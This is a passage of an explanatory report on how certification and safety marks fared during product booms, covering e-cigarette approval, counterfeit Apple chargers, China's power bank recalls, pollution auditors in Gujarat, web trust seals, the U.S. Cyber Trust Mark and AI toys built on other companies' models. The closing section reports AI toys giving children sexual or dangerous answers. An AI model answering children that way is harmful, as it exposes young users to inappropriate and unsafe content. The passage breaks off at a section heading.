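Critics argue that approval itself created much of the illegal market. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, says a lack of legal choices pushes customers towards illicit products, although it credits the FDA with cutting its backlog by about 70% in 2025. In *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, Jacob Sullum complained that vapes face burdens that cigarettes do not, even though vapes are far less hazardous. Large companies can more easily afford the studies and lawyers that approval requires. Two of the best-known authorised brands belong to big cigarette makers, NJOY to Altria and Vuse to Reynolds.

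Yet the big companies are unhappy too. In September 2026 Altria's subsidiaries sued the FDA in Texas, arguing that the agency had never complied with the 180-day limit (Altria, 2026). Reynolds companies asked to join. They say the delays hold their products back for years while illegal Chinese ones flood the market, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*. The approval system seems to have protected the big companies from small companies that obey the law, but not from sellers who ignore it.

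The December 2025 sales figures partly support the critics. Almost all tobacco-flavoured sales were legal, and every sale in the fruit and sweet category, where no legal product existed, was illegal. But about three quarters of menthol sales were unauthorised, even though the FDA had authorised some menthol products. Approving a few products in a popular flavour does not seem to be enough to displace illegal ones while shops can sell the illegal ones at little risk.

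*Making It Easier to Leave Cigarettes Behind* (2026), from the free-market R Street Institute, proposes judging reform by whether more adults quit cigarettes without more young people starting to vape. Glas may provide some of the first evidence because, as a condition of approval, it must track how well its youth protections work and report the results to the FDA.

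## What do fake chargers and recalled power banks show about safety marks?

American shopkeepers often cannot tell a legal e-cigarette from an illegal one. A visible safety mark should make such checks easy, but counterfeiters can copy it, as they did on fake Apple phone chargers in the 2010s. A genuine mark can also mislead buyers if a factory changes the product after a laboratory has approved it. Something like this seems to have happened with the battery cells in many of the power banks that Chinese brands recalled in 2025.

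### How a charger keeps the mains away from the phone

A phone charger, or adapter, converts mains electricity at 100 to 240 volts to 5 volts for the phone. Its most important safety part is a small transformer, which has two coils of wire wound close together. Current from the mains creates a changing magnetic field in the first coil, which produces a low voltage in the second coil to power the phone. No wire connects the two coils, a separation engineers call isolation.

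If the insulation between a charger's coils breaks down, mains voltage can reach the charging cable and the phone. Someone holding the phone while touching an earthed object, such as a tap, can then get a fatal shock. A badly isolated charger may still supply 5 volts and charge the phone normally, so its owner gets no warning.

### The deaths of 2013 and Apple's exchange programme

In July 2013 the press reported that a Chinese flight attendant had died of an electric shock, apparently after answering her iPhone while it was plugged into a third-party charger (Elmer-DeWitt 2013, in *Apple*, a Fortune column). The evidence is firmer for the death that year of a man in Thailand, who was found holding an iPhone plugged into a wall socket. UL's *Counterfeit iPhone Adapters* (2016) reports that Thailand's telecommunications regulator investigated and concluded that Apple had not made the adapter,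 which was improperly shielded or grounded.

Apple responded with an exchange programme that ran from August 16 to October 18, 2013. Customers worried about a USB adapter could hand it in and buy a genuine one for $10 instead of $19, limited to one for each Apple device they owned, according to The Next Web's *Apple launches program to replace USB power adapters amid safety concerns* (2013). They did not have to work out whether their adapter was a fake, which few could have done. But they still had to pay $10, when a fake could sell for as little as a dollar.

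### UL's test of 400 counterfeit adapters

UL engineers in Canada later tested 400 counterfeit Apple adapters, all with unauthorised UL marks. They had obtained the adapters from sources in eight countries, including the United States, China, Thailand and Australia.

In the electric strength test, the engineers applied a high voltage between the mains side and the phone side and measured how much current got through. Only three of the 400 adapters passed. The engineers opened some of the failed adapters and found that the two coils were not properly separated and that the second lacked the triple-insulated wire found in genuine Apple adapters.

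The touch current test is closer to ordinary use. The engineers ran each adapter slightly above its rated voltage and measured the current that leaked to earth through the case or cable, as it would through the body of someone touching them. Twelve adapters leaked enough to electrocute someone. Some of the fakes also damaged the test equipment.

UL's headline failure rate of 99% comes from the electric strength test, which stresses the insulation more than normal use does. It shows that almost none of the fakes had a safety margin. About 3% could kill a user at close to normal voltage, which is still far too high for something connected to a phone that people hold to their ear.

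The adapters were already known to be fakes, so the test also cannot show how many of the chargers sold with a UL mark are counterfeit. Apple offered some evidence in October 2016, when it sued a supplier called Mobile Star. Over nine months, Apple had bought well over 100 iPhones, chargers and cables sold as genuine through Fulfillment by Amazon, a service in which Amazon stores and ships other sellers' goods. Almost 90% were not authentic, according to AppleInsider's *UL safety testing shows 95% of third-party iPhone chargers lack safeguards*. This was a claim in a lawsuit, and Apple may well have bought from listings it already suspected, so the share among all such goods was probably lower. But fake chargers were evidently still getting through after Amazon withdrew hoverboards over fire risks earlier that year.

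### How a buyer can check a mark

UL advised buyers to look for spelling mistakes such as "Abble", an unusually low price, and adapters sold loose in bins. These signs help buyers spot careless fakes, but they are less useful online, where the buyer sees only a photograph, which could show a genuine adapter.

UL's newer marks include an identifier that buyers can look up in its database, and some have a QR code. Looking up the identifier helps if a counterfeiter invented it, but if the counterfeiter copied it from a genuine adapter, the search leads to a genuine certificate. A mark therefore protects buyers only if they can verify that it belongs to the product in front of them, and in 2016 hardly any buyer of a phone charger could do that.

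Buyers also cannot check the laboratory that tested a product. In early 2026 the CPSC withdrew its accreditation from four testing laboratories in China after finding unreliable and falsified results, according to *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Launches Crackdown on Fake Safety Labels* (2026). Selling a product with a counterfeit certification mark is already illegal in the United States. In May the agency asked businesses, laboratories and the public how common such marks are, how to detect them and what else it could do under its existing powers.

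### Compulsory certification in China

Power banks are portable batteries for charging phones. In the United States they have mostly come under voluntary standards, but China requires a certificate under its China Compulsory Certification system, whose mark is known as CCC or 3C.

Chinese regulators added power banks and lithium-ion batteries to the mandatory certification system on August 1, 2023. A year later it became illegal to make, sell or import them without a certificate. Sixth Tone's *China Bans Unsafe Power Banks From Flights Amid Safety Fears* (2025) reports that certification costs about 30,000 yuan ($4,200) and takes three to six months. A certificate lasts five years. Some small makers reportedly avoided the process by paying as little as 2,900 yuan to borrow another factory's certificate.

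Other companies copied the mark. 赵 (2026), in *无3C认证、不符国标要求 充电宝质量安全案例公布*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua, describes a raid on an electronics company in Dongguan in November 2025. Inspectors found 5,950 power banks with CCC marks that the company had no right to use. They also found 425 power banks of a certified model, but these did not match the certificate and failed the national standard. The authorities confiscated the goods and fined the company 75,000 yuan, about half the goods' value.

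### The recalls of June 2025

In early June 2025 several Beijing universities told students to stop using 20,000 milliamp-hour power banks made by Romoss, one of China's biggest brands, because they seemed more likely than others to explode while charging. Romoss's customer service replied that the products met national standards. On June 16 the company recalled 491,745 of them.

Anker, a larger company that sells most of its products abroad, followed with a recall on June 20. It had already announced a separate American recall of an older model, the PowerCore 10000, after 19 reports of fires and explosions.

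| Company and products | Country | Date announced | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anker, PowerCore 10000 | United States | June 12, 2025 | About 1,158,000 |
| Romoss, three models | China | June 16, 2025 | 491,745 |
| Anker, seven models | China | June 20, 2025 | About 713,000 |
| Anker, five models | United States | September 18, 2025 | About 481,000 |

The figures come from CPSC's *More than One Million Anker Power Banks Recalled* (2025) and *Anker Power Banks Recalled Due to Fire and Burn Hazards* (2025), 吴's *罗马仕宣布召回超49万台充电宝* (2025), and KrASIA's *China's power bank crisis*. The September recall was the American part of a worldwide recall that Anker began on June 30. Companies in China recalled 1.3977 million power banks in 2025, according to People's Daily figures in LeiTech's *'Compliant with design' does not equate to 'certified.'* (2026), so Romoss and Anker accounted for about 86%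 of them.

The recalls went slowly. By July 3 Romoss owners had returned or safely disposed of 79,891 units, about 16% of those recalled, according to SMM's *74 3C certificates of Amprius were suspended or revoked* (2025). Several courier companies refused to carry power banks, and some owners waited weeks for refunds because Romoss's online shop account had run out of money. Anker posted more than 100,000 fire-safe bags to its customers.

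The market regulator suspended certificates at both companies. For Romoss, the suspension covered every power bank it made, and the big Chinese shopping sites removed all its products, according to TechNode's *ROMOSS suspends production for six months* (2025). The company stopped production on July 7 and put most of its workers on leave, paying them 80% of the local minimum wage.

### The shared battery supplier

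Press reports traced many of the faults to Apex (Wuxi), which made battery cells for Romoss, Anker, Xiaomi, Baseus and others. It had produced more than 100 million cells by the end of 2023. Some reports called it Amprius, its name until 2022, but Amprius Technologies, an American battery company, says it has no connection with Apex and has never made power bank batteries.

On June 10, 2025, six days before the Romoss recall, Apex temporarily lost its certification because a manufacturer had improperly altered the separator material in its cells, according to *Chinese Power Bank Giant Romoss Halts Production for Six Months* (Liu, 2025). By early July, the certification body had suspended or revoked all 74 of Apex's certificates, and the local regulator had sealed the company's lithium batteries and opened an investigation.

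The exact cause has not been established. Anker said a supplier had changed raw materials without permission, and KrASIA reported that Anker's own inquiry pointed to the cathode, one of the two electrodes, and not to the separator between them. The market regulator blamed metal particles that got into the cells during manufacture. Both explanations could be true, since a metal particle can pierce the separator, and a weaker separator is easier to pierce. Either fault can short-circuit the cell from inside, where a protection circuit can't stop it. Regulators would need different inspections to catch the two faults, because stray metal results from poor factory hygiene, while a new separator or cathode material is a change somebody chose to make after approval.

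The Romoss recall is weaker evidence against China's certificates than it first appears. Romoss made the recalled units between June 5, 2023, and July 31, 2024, the day before certificates became mandatory, though some units may have had them anyway. Anker's recall probably included units made after the requirement began, because the affected products were on sale in Canada until June 2025.

The certification system acted against Apex before the two brands announced their Chinese recalls, but about two years after Romoss made the first of the recalled units. Anker needed months to find the cathode changes, and KrASIA reported that a brand's routine safety tests often miss defects in a cell's materials. A brand that buys cells by the hundred thousand can test only a few of them, so it relies on the supplier's certificate much as its customers rely on the mark on the case.

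When many brands buy from one supplier, a single fault can make all their certificates unreliable at once, and the same could happen to AI applications that run on one company's model. A buyer who switched from Romoss to Anker for safety could have ended up with cells from the same factory. Some Apex customers may not have received bad cells, though, so being on its client list does not prove that a brand's products were dangerous.

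Contaminated cells can also end up in different kinds of product. In October 2025 Anker's Japanese branch recalled the PowerCore 10000 and three speaker models because a cell supplier had poorly controlled debris from cutting electrodes, according to アンカー・ジャパン's *Anker グループ 4 製品に関するお詫びと自主回収のお知らせ* (2025). The PowerCore 10000 was the model recalled in the United States on June 12.

Price competition partly explains why so many brands depended on the same supplier. A Romoss power bank that sold for 129 to 149 yuan in 2021 cost 69 yuan by the end of 2024, and the cell often accounts for more than half the cost of a power bank. But Apex was one of the more expensive suppliers, so the brands had not simply chosen the cheapest cells. After the recalls, Anker moved to Amperex Technology Limited (ATL), which makes batteries for Apple. KrASIA's source said ATL required orders of at least 500,000 units,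 payment in advance and a six-month wait. Many smaller brands could not meet those terms.

### The ban on domestic flights

On June 26, 2025, China's aviation regulator issued an emergency notice about power banks. From June 28, passengers on domestic flights could not carry one with a missing or unclear 3C mark, or one from a recalled model or batch, according to the Beijing government's *Effective Today* (2025). Power banks had caught fire or smoked on 15 flights so far that year, about twice as many as in the same period of 2024.

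Airport staff could check for a mark in seconds, as they needed to, but the mark is only a rough guide to danger. Travellers could lose a safe power bank they had bought before the certification system covered it, while a power bank with a copied mark could pass. To catch recalled models, staff also had to check the model and batch. The ban probably still kept many of the worst products off planes, because makers who skip certification are also likely to use cheaper cells.

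### Codes and a new standard in 2026

China has since tried to make the mark easier to verify. Under a notice from 国家认监委 (2025), China's certification regulator, power banks certified from March 1, 2026, must have a QR code beside the CCC mark. The rule will cover all newly sold certified power banks from March 1, 2027. A buyer who scans the code can see the maker, the model, the certificate number and whether the certificate is still valid. Counterfeiters can copy the code too, but a buyer who scans a copy may notice that the maker or model is wrong.

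A new mandatory standard, GB 47372-2026, appeared on March 31, 2026, and takes effect on April 1, 2027. It deals more directly with the cells:

- **Puncture test.** The laboratory pushes a needle into the cell to create a short circuit inside it. None of the tests UL described for hoverboards does this.
- **Ageing test.** After repeated charging, the laboratory checks for deposits of lithium metal, which can cause an internal short circuit in an older cell.
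- **Monitoring.** The power bank must track its own voltage and temperature and store a record of anything abnormal.
- **Identity code.** Every unit needs its own code, which buyers can use to look up details such as the brand of the battery inside.
- **Factory controls.** Makers must control their raw materials and production process.

The identity code could be most useful after another fault like the one at Apex. If the records are accurate, owners and regulators could find the power banks with a particular supplier's cells without waiting for each brand's recall. The factory controls address changes made after approval, but they depend on inspectors finding those changes. CAICT's *GB 47372-2026 "Technical Specifications for the Safety of Mobile Power Supplies"* (2026) says people can keep using certified power banks they already own, so older products will remain in use for years.

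In September 2026 the market regulator said it had clearly curbed the production and sale of uncertified power banks, though this is its assessment of its own work (吴, 2026, *市场监管总局：生产销售无CCC认证充电宝已得到明显遏制*). Certifiers had by then issued the first 32 certificates under new rules for power banks (卢, 2026, *新版充电宝3C认证实施规则落地 已发出首批32张3C认证证书*).

The new codes have already caused trouble for Anker. ChinaTechNews' *Anker Halts Sales of Two Power Bank Models Over Labeling Rules* (2026) reports that its certificates for two new models were suspended on November 30, 2026, just over four months after approval. Anker stopped selling both models. It said that the characters printed on the cases did not follow the rules for matching them to its internal product codes, but that the batteries were safe and met the new standard. If Anker is right, a labelling error led to the suspension of its certificates just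 as suspect battery cells had in 2025, and a buyer who checked only whether a certificate was valid could not have told the two problems apart.

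## When does certification make products safer?

Certification makes products safer when makers of unsafe products struggle to get certified, and when retailers, customs officers or others who control sales turn away uncertified products. Either condition can fail. Companies usually pay the certifiers that check them, which gives certifiers a reason to be lenient. Economists who studied pollution audits in India found that auditors had passed most of the plants that exceeded the limit for soot and dust. On the early web, sites with a well-known trust seal were less trustworthy on average than sites without one.

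### Why careful makers lose sales

A shopper can compare the price, speed and colour of two hoverboards but not their battery cells. The economist Akerlof (1970) analysed such a market in *The Market for "Lemons"*, with used cars as the example. The owner knows whether a car is a "lemon", American slang for a bad car, but the buyer does not, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price.

To illustrate Akerlof's model, suppose owners value their cars at anything from nothing to $2,000, spread evenly, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does. Every car should sell. But at a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody pays $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, and the average value to buyers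 falls to about $560. The same thing happens at every price, so no car sells.

The hoverboard market did not shrink in 2015 as it would have in Akerlof's model, probably because buyers in that model know the average quality of what is on sale, while most hoverboard buyers did not yet know that boards caught fire. Once buyers found out in December, airlines and Amazon dropped the whole category, including safe boards.

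The model also takes the quality of each car as given, whereas a factory chooses its battery cells. Akerlof noted that when buyers judge by a market-wide average, the reward for good quality goes mainly to the group rather than the individual seller. A factory that bought better cells in 2015 bore the full cost but barely improved the reputation of hoverboards in general. Many importers didn't know what was inside their boards either, so the same problem existed between the factory and the brand.

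Akerlof listed several institutions that help buyers, including guarantees, brand names and licences. They work badly in a copycat boom. A guarantee from a seller who may disappear is worth little, and a brand that is a few months old has little reputation to lose. Brand names also depend on customers noticing poor quality and buying elsewhere next time, and the owner of a badly insulated phone charger may never notice the defect.

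Certification can make up for what buyers don't know about a product if they have good reason to believe it. Akerlof wrote that schools, which certify workers' skills to employers, "must be credible". In a lemons market, bad products drag down the price of good ones. The economist David Autor, in lecture notes quoted in Athenarium's *Cars and lemons*, described the opposite case. If sellers can credibly disclose quality at low cost, those with good products do so, and buyers assume the worst of the rest, which lowers the price of bad products.

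Even with a perfect safety mark, a buyer who understands the risk of a battery fire may not pay extra to protect the neighbours. This is an argument for a mandatory standard, because a voluntary mark works only to the extent that buyers or gatekeepers care about it.

### Why rules usually follow harm

Safety rules often follow disasters, partly for legal reasons. The CPSC has to show an unreasonable risk before it writes a rule, and the most persuasive evidence of a risk is a record of injuries. Engineers also need to know how a product fails before they can design a good test for it. Politics matters too. A rule immediately imposes costs on firms that know they will be affected and can object, while the people it will save do not know who they are. After a disaster, supporters of a rule can point to identifiable victims.

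Steam boilers followed this pattern in the United States. They exploded in factories and on steamboats throughout the nineteenth century. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat Sultana blew up on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened the next year and inspected the boilers it insured. In March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts adopted boiler rules in 1907, and Ohio did so in 1911. Boiler makers who sold in several states now faced different rules in each, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a common boiler code. States and cities then wrote the code into their laws.

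One state's binding rule on boilers came before the national standard and helped to produce it, whereas hoverboards have a standard but no binding rule yet.

### How fast the response was in each case

The table compares hoverboards and e-cigarettes in the United States with power banks in China. The starting dates are rough, especially for power banks, which had caught fire before 2025.

| | Hoverboards | E-cigarettes | Power banks |
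|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the count | October 2015, house fires in London | 2011, first reports of fires and explosions to the FDA | Early June 2025, warnings from Beijing universities |
| Time to a standard | Three to four months | Several years, for electrical systems only | Already existed; a stricter one took about ten months |
| Time to a recall | About nine months | No market-wide recall; large seizures in 2024 and 2025 | Within weeks |
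| Time to a binding rule | None after 11 years; proposed in June 2026 | Five years, but makers did not have to apply until the ninth | Already in force |
| First gatekeeper to act | British border officers; in the US, airlines | None early on; most shops kept selling | Universities, then a certification body |
| Could an existing standard be adapted? | Yes, from battery standards | Yes for batteries, no for nicotine | Yes |
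| What went wrong afterwards | Fatal fires continued, one of them traced to a board with a UL label | About 69% of tracked sales in December 2025 were unauthorised | Older units stayed in use, and a labelling dispute led to the suspension of two Anker certificates |

Visible harm seems to have helped only when a lot of it happened in a short time. Exploding e-cigarettes are as easy to recognise as burning hoverboards, but at first they reached the news only a few times a year, while the CPSC was hearing of several hoverboard fires a week in the winter of 2015. Addiction develops more slowly and produces no single event for a newspaper to cover.

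UL saved time on its hoverboard standard by extending its existing tests for cells and battery packs to the whole board. Other factors must also matter, since the same battery knowledge was available for e-cigarettes and UL's standard for them still took years. Nicotine was harder still because no laboratory test shows whether a flavour will help more smokers than it harms teenagers.

Gatekeepers explain more of the difference. Most hoverboards passed through a few ports, a few airlines and a few very large retailers, all of which could drop the category at little cost. E-cigarettes sell through a huge number of convenience stores and vape shops, and a shop that stopped selling them would lose customers who come back every week to nearby shops.

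The other advantage was a binding rule that was already in force. Chinese regulators could suspend a power bank maker's certificate without first proving its products defective. British officers stopped hoverboards partly because many had illegal plugs. The FDA's law was also strict, but it didn't cover e-cigarettes until their boom was under way. Approval before sale probably works best when it is required before a boom begins.

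Fake Apple chargers show the limits of all this, because a safety mark for chargers already existed and counterfeiters simply copied it.

Three cases are too few to show which condition matters most. All three went wrong, so there is no comparison with a boom in which many small makers copied a product and nobody got hurt. The fires after 2016 also showed that a fast response does not guarantee a safe product.

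### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

It is hard to measure whether certifiers become lenient because the companies they check pay them, since this requires a second, independent check of the same product. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) arranged second checks of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor is supposed to visit three times, measure pollutants in the air and waste water, and send a report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules barred auditors from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off anyone who filed false reports.

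Audit prices suggested that the safeguards were not working. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half under the old system. For the other 233 plants they made four changes in 2009 and 2010:

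- **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, so a plant could not shop around for a lenient one.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit.
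- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). Back-checks of the same plants found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of back-check readings fell in that range. A reading just under the limit probably looked more believable than a very low one, and an auditor could report it without measuring anything. Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

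The changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both halves of the experiment at once also reported more pollution at the plants covered by the reform, so the system of hiring and payment seems to have caused much of the false reporting. But auditors still misreported some results under the reform, putting 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

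Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, independent measurements were 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the reformed plants than at the others. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Honest audits changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to act on the results. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

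Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not say how much each contributed. They argued that the changes depend on one another. If only fees rose, auditors could keep the money and go on inventing readings. If only back-checks were added, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency, because plants would still choose whom to hire. Random assignment alone would fail if fees stayed too low to pay for the work. The pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants jumped when accuracy pay began, which is some separate evidence for that change.

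The researchers estimated the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though they called these figures tentative. They had raised the money for the auditors' fees themselves, so a permanent scheme would need another source, such as a levy on all the plants. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the back-checkers might begin to collude with the auditors.

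It is less clear how far the result applies to product safety. Gujarat had dozens of small audit firms competing on price, whereas a large certifier has a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accepted that a market with a few large firms gives better incentives, but they thought reputation was not enough without oversight, based on the recent American record, including that of the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis. Product testing has had similar problems, including falsified results from CPSC-accredited laboratories in China.

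Factory inspections are less independent than Gujarat's back-checks, because the inspectors work for the certifier and the maker pays for the visits. A regulator could do the equivalent of back-checks by buying certified products from ordinary shops and having a different laboratory test them. This would catch copied marks, careless laboratories and some changes of parts, but it would be much worse at finding a defect that affects one battery cell in thousands.

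### A trust seal that attracted worse websites

A lax certifier misses bad products and can also attract them, because a dishonest seller has more to gain from a certification seal than a seller people already trust does.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, looked for this effect in TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices for a fee of up to $7,999 a year. Edelman started from a simple condition. A seal should raise a buyer's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

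P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, applied its results to about half a million of the most popular sites.

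By this measure, 94.6% of sites with TRUSTe's seal were trustworthy, compared with 97.5% of the rest. Certified sites were therefore more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy (5.4% against 2.5%). Edelman's condition also failed, since about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with about 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. The result held after Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with email forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

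TRUSTe had little contact with the sites it certified, relying mainly on their own descriptions of what they did and on complaints from users. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and none led it to require a change at any member site.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when an early version of the study appeared. It said that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to make changes first. Even if both statements are true, they don't refute Edelman, because a certifier can reject some applicants and still certify a group that is worse than average. A better objection is that the seal covered privacy policies, while SiteAdvisor measured other problems, including spam and spyware. A site could follow TRUSTe's rules and still send its users hundreds of emails a week. But Edelman argued that ordinary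 users read the seal as a general sign of good business practice. A hoverboard buyer could read a safety mark in the same way.

Edelman suggested that users were slow to learn how poor a guide the seal was, so later members benefited from the reputation of the good companies that joined early. SiteAdvisor's later tests found none of TRUSTe's 28 members from January 1998 untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. These figures are based on how each site behaved when SiteAdvisor tested it, and some sites had probably behaved differently before then.

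A rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better. It was run by the Better Business Bureau, a network of local business associations, and required applicants to join a local bureau and have a good record of handling complaints. All but three of its 287 certified sites in the sample were trustworthy, though with so few sites the advantage over uncertified ones was not statistically significant. Its checks were slow and it had a backlog of applicants. It had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. Certifiers in a copycat boom also have to choose between thorough checks and quick ones, because the products are already on their way to the shops.

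Edelman proposed making certifiers liable for negligent mistakes, and publishing the complaints they receive. Liability would make a certifier more like Hartford Steam Boiler, which had to pay when a boiler it had insured blew up.

Gatekeepers can also change who applies for a mark. TRUSTe's seal was optional, so the sites that applied were those that expected to profit from it. When Amazon or a customs service requires certification, both careful and careless makers have to apply. The certifier may still be too lenient, but the certified products are no longer a self-selected group.

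### The U.S. Cyber Trust Mark

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is trying to create a voluntary security label for connected devices such as cameras and smart thermostats. Its *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024) describes a label with a QR code that links to a public registry with more detailed security information about the product. Private organisations will certify products under the FCC's supervision, and a lead administrator will develop the standards and tests.

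Progress has been slow. The Biden administration announced the programme in July 2023, and its rules took effect in August 2024. UL, the first lead administrator, withdrew in December 2025 after FCC chairman Brendan Carr launched a national security review into its ties to China, according to Nextgov's *FCC selects ioXt Alliance to lead cyber labeling program* (2026). In April 2026 the FCC replaced it with the ioXt Alliance, an American non-profit that certifies connected devices. The FCC added two more certifying bodies in August, according to its *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026), but conditional approval does not yet allow any of them to certify products.

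On October 27, 2026, the FCC asked for comments on how to run the Cyber Trust Mark label. Olivia Trusty, the commissioner in charge, wants it on products in 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026). The security requirements, tests and registry are still unfinished.

The programme lacks most of the conditions that made the hoverboard response fast. A hacked camera usually keeps working, so its owner may not notice, and attackers can use it against other people. No airline or customs service demands the label. Companies also have a reason to hesitate, because the FCC declined to give certified products a "safe harbour", or protection from lawsuits if someone hacks them anyway. The label is a claim about security, and a customer could later use it against the company in court.

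Some of the FCC's questions address weaknesses in other certificates. *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency asked about checks after sale, complaints, products that break the rules, and what happens when an administrator withdraws. Under the proposal, makers would have to renew their certification every three years, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). The FCC is also considering more frequent checks on baby monitors, home security cameras and children's products. Comments are due by December 23.

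Renewal matters more for a connected device than for a phone charger, because new attacks can make the device unsafe even if nothing inside it changes. But three years is a long time between renewals when a maker can send out new software at any time. The programme's independence will also depend on how it assigns certifying bodies. If manufacturers can choose among them, they could look for the most lenient one, as Gujarat's factories did, unless the common tests are strict enough to leave little room for discretion.

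## What harm have AI applications built quickly on other firms' models caused?

The best-documented harms come from children's toys that gave sexual or dangerous answers and from a chat app that left about 300 million private messages open to strangers. In most of these cases the model worked much as its provider intended, and the faults came from the app maker's own work or from putting a model meant for adults into a product for children. Outsiders found the faults by testing the products. Nobody counts the people these products have hurt, so the total harm is unknown.

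### How many products and makers there are

Among AI applications, AI toys have had the boom most like that of hoverboards. An AI toy is usually a stuffed animal or small robot that sends a child's words over the internet to a chatbot and plays the answer aloud. China had more than 1,500 AI toy companies in 2025, according to *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), a report by the consumer advocacy group US PIRG Education Fund. Newsgd, a Guangdong news site, reported 2,450 registered Chinese companies related to smart toys by late 2025, but that category probably includes toys without a chatbot.

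Both figures are higher than the number of factories that made hoverboards in 2015, which was about 1,000. But a registered company may not be making anything yet, and without earlier counts it is impossible to tell how fast the number grew.

Other evidence suggests fast growth. Caixin's *China's AI Toy Story* (2026) describes a year-long "frenzy" in China's toy industry. In July 2025 an AI toy conference in Shenzhen drew more than 600 toy and hardware makers (Zhang, *Smart play and companionship*, 2025). An AI companion doll was among the ten hottest products of 2025 on the Chinese shopping site Taobao (Ji, *The double-edged sword of smart toys in China*, 2026).

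Sales still look small next to those of hoverboards. Robopoet, the maker of a 399-yuan plush toy called Fuzozo, told Shenzhen Government Online that it had sold about 100,000 of them in 2025 and hoped to sell a million in 2026. At the peak of the hoverboard boom, American ports may have received 100,000 boards in two and a half days.

The toys have also reached Western shops. In November 2026 a coalition of child safety groups found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site, priced from $29 to $499, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Mortimer's *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (2026) reported at least 28 on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing.

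Companion apps, which let people chat with an artificial friend or lover, also multiplied quickly. In August 2025 the research firm Appfigures counted 337 that were earning money, 128 of which (38%) had come out since January. Companion apps took in $82 million in the first half of the year, according to Appetizer Mobile (2025).

The evidence for a copycat boom in AI applications as a whole is weaker. Sensor Tower, another app research firm, found that health, education, lifestyle and finance each had more than 200 apps that added AI terms or launched with them in the first half of 2025. That shows how widely AI was spreading, but a budgeting app that adds a chatbot isn't copying one successful product as hoverboard factories did.

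### How little a maker needs

Toys could talk to children before chatbots existed. In 2015 Mattel sold Hello Barbie, which sent a child's voice over the internet and replied with the best match from thousands of lines prepared by writers. Mattel later withdrew the doll after a backlash over hacking and privacy. A tester could have read every line before the doll went on sale. A company that uses a chatbot doesn't need the writers, but nobody can read its toy's answers in advance.

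The hardware is also simple. Kumma, a teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy, has its battery, microphone, speaker and internet connection in one box that zips inside the toy. A factory that already makes stuffed animals could presumably fit a similar box into any of them.

Developers can get access to a model in minutes. Futurism's *Model Behavior* reported that PIRG tested how easily a developer could sign up with five model providers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. It built only the software that determines what such a toy will talk about, not a finished toy.

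PIRG published these results in March 2026, along with a count of more than 20 toys that used OpenAI's technology, according to Gadget Review's *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. OpenAI had told PIRG in 2025 that it barred children under 13 from using its models. However, it let other companies build products for young children on them if they followed its rules on protecting minors. It also offered those companies tools for detecting harmful content, but PIRG could not establish whether toy makers had to use them.

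### Where a fault can come from

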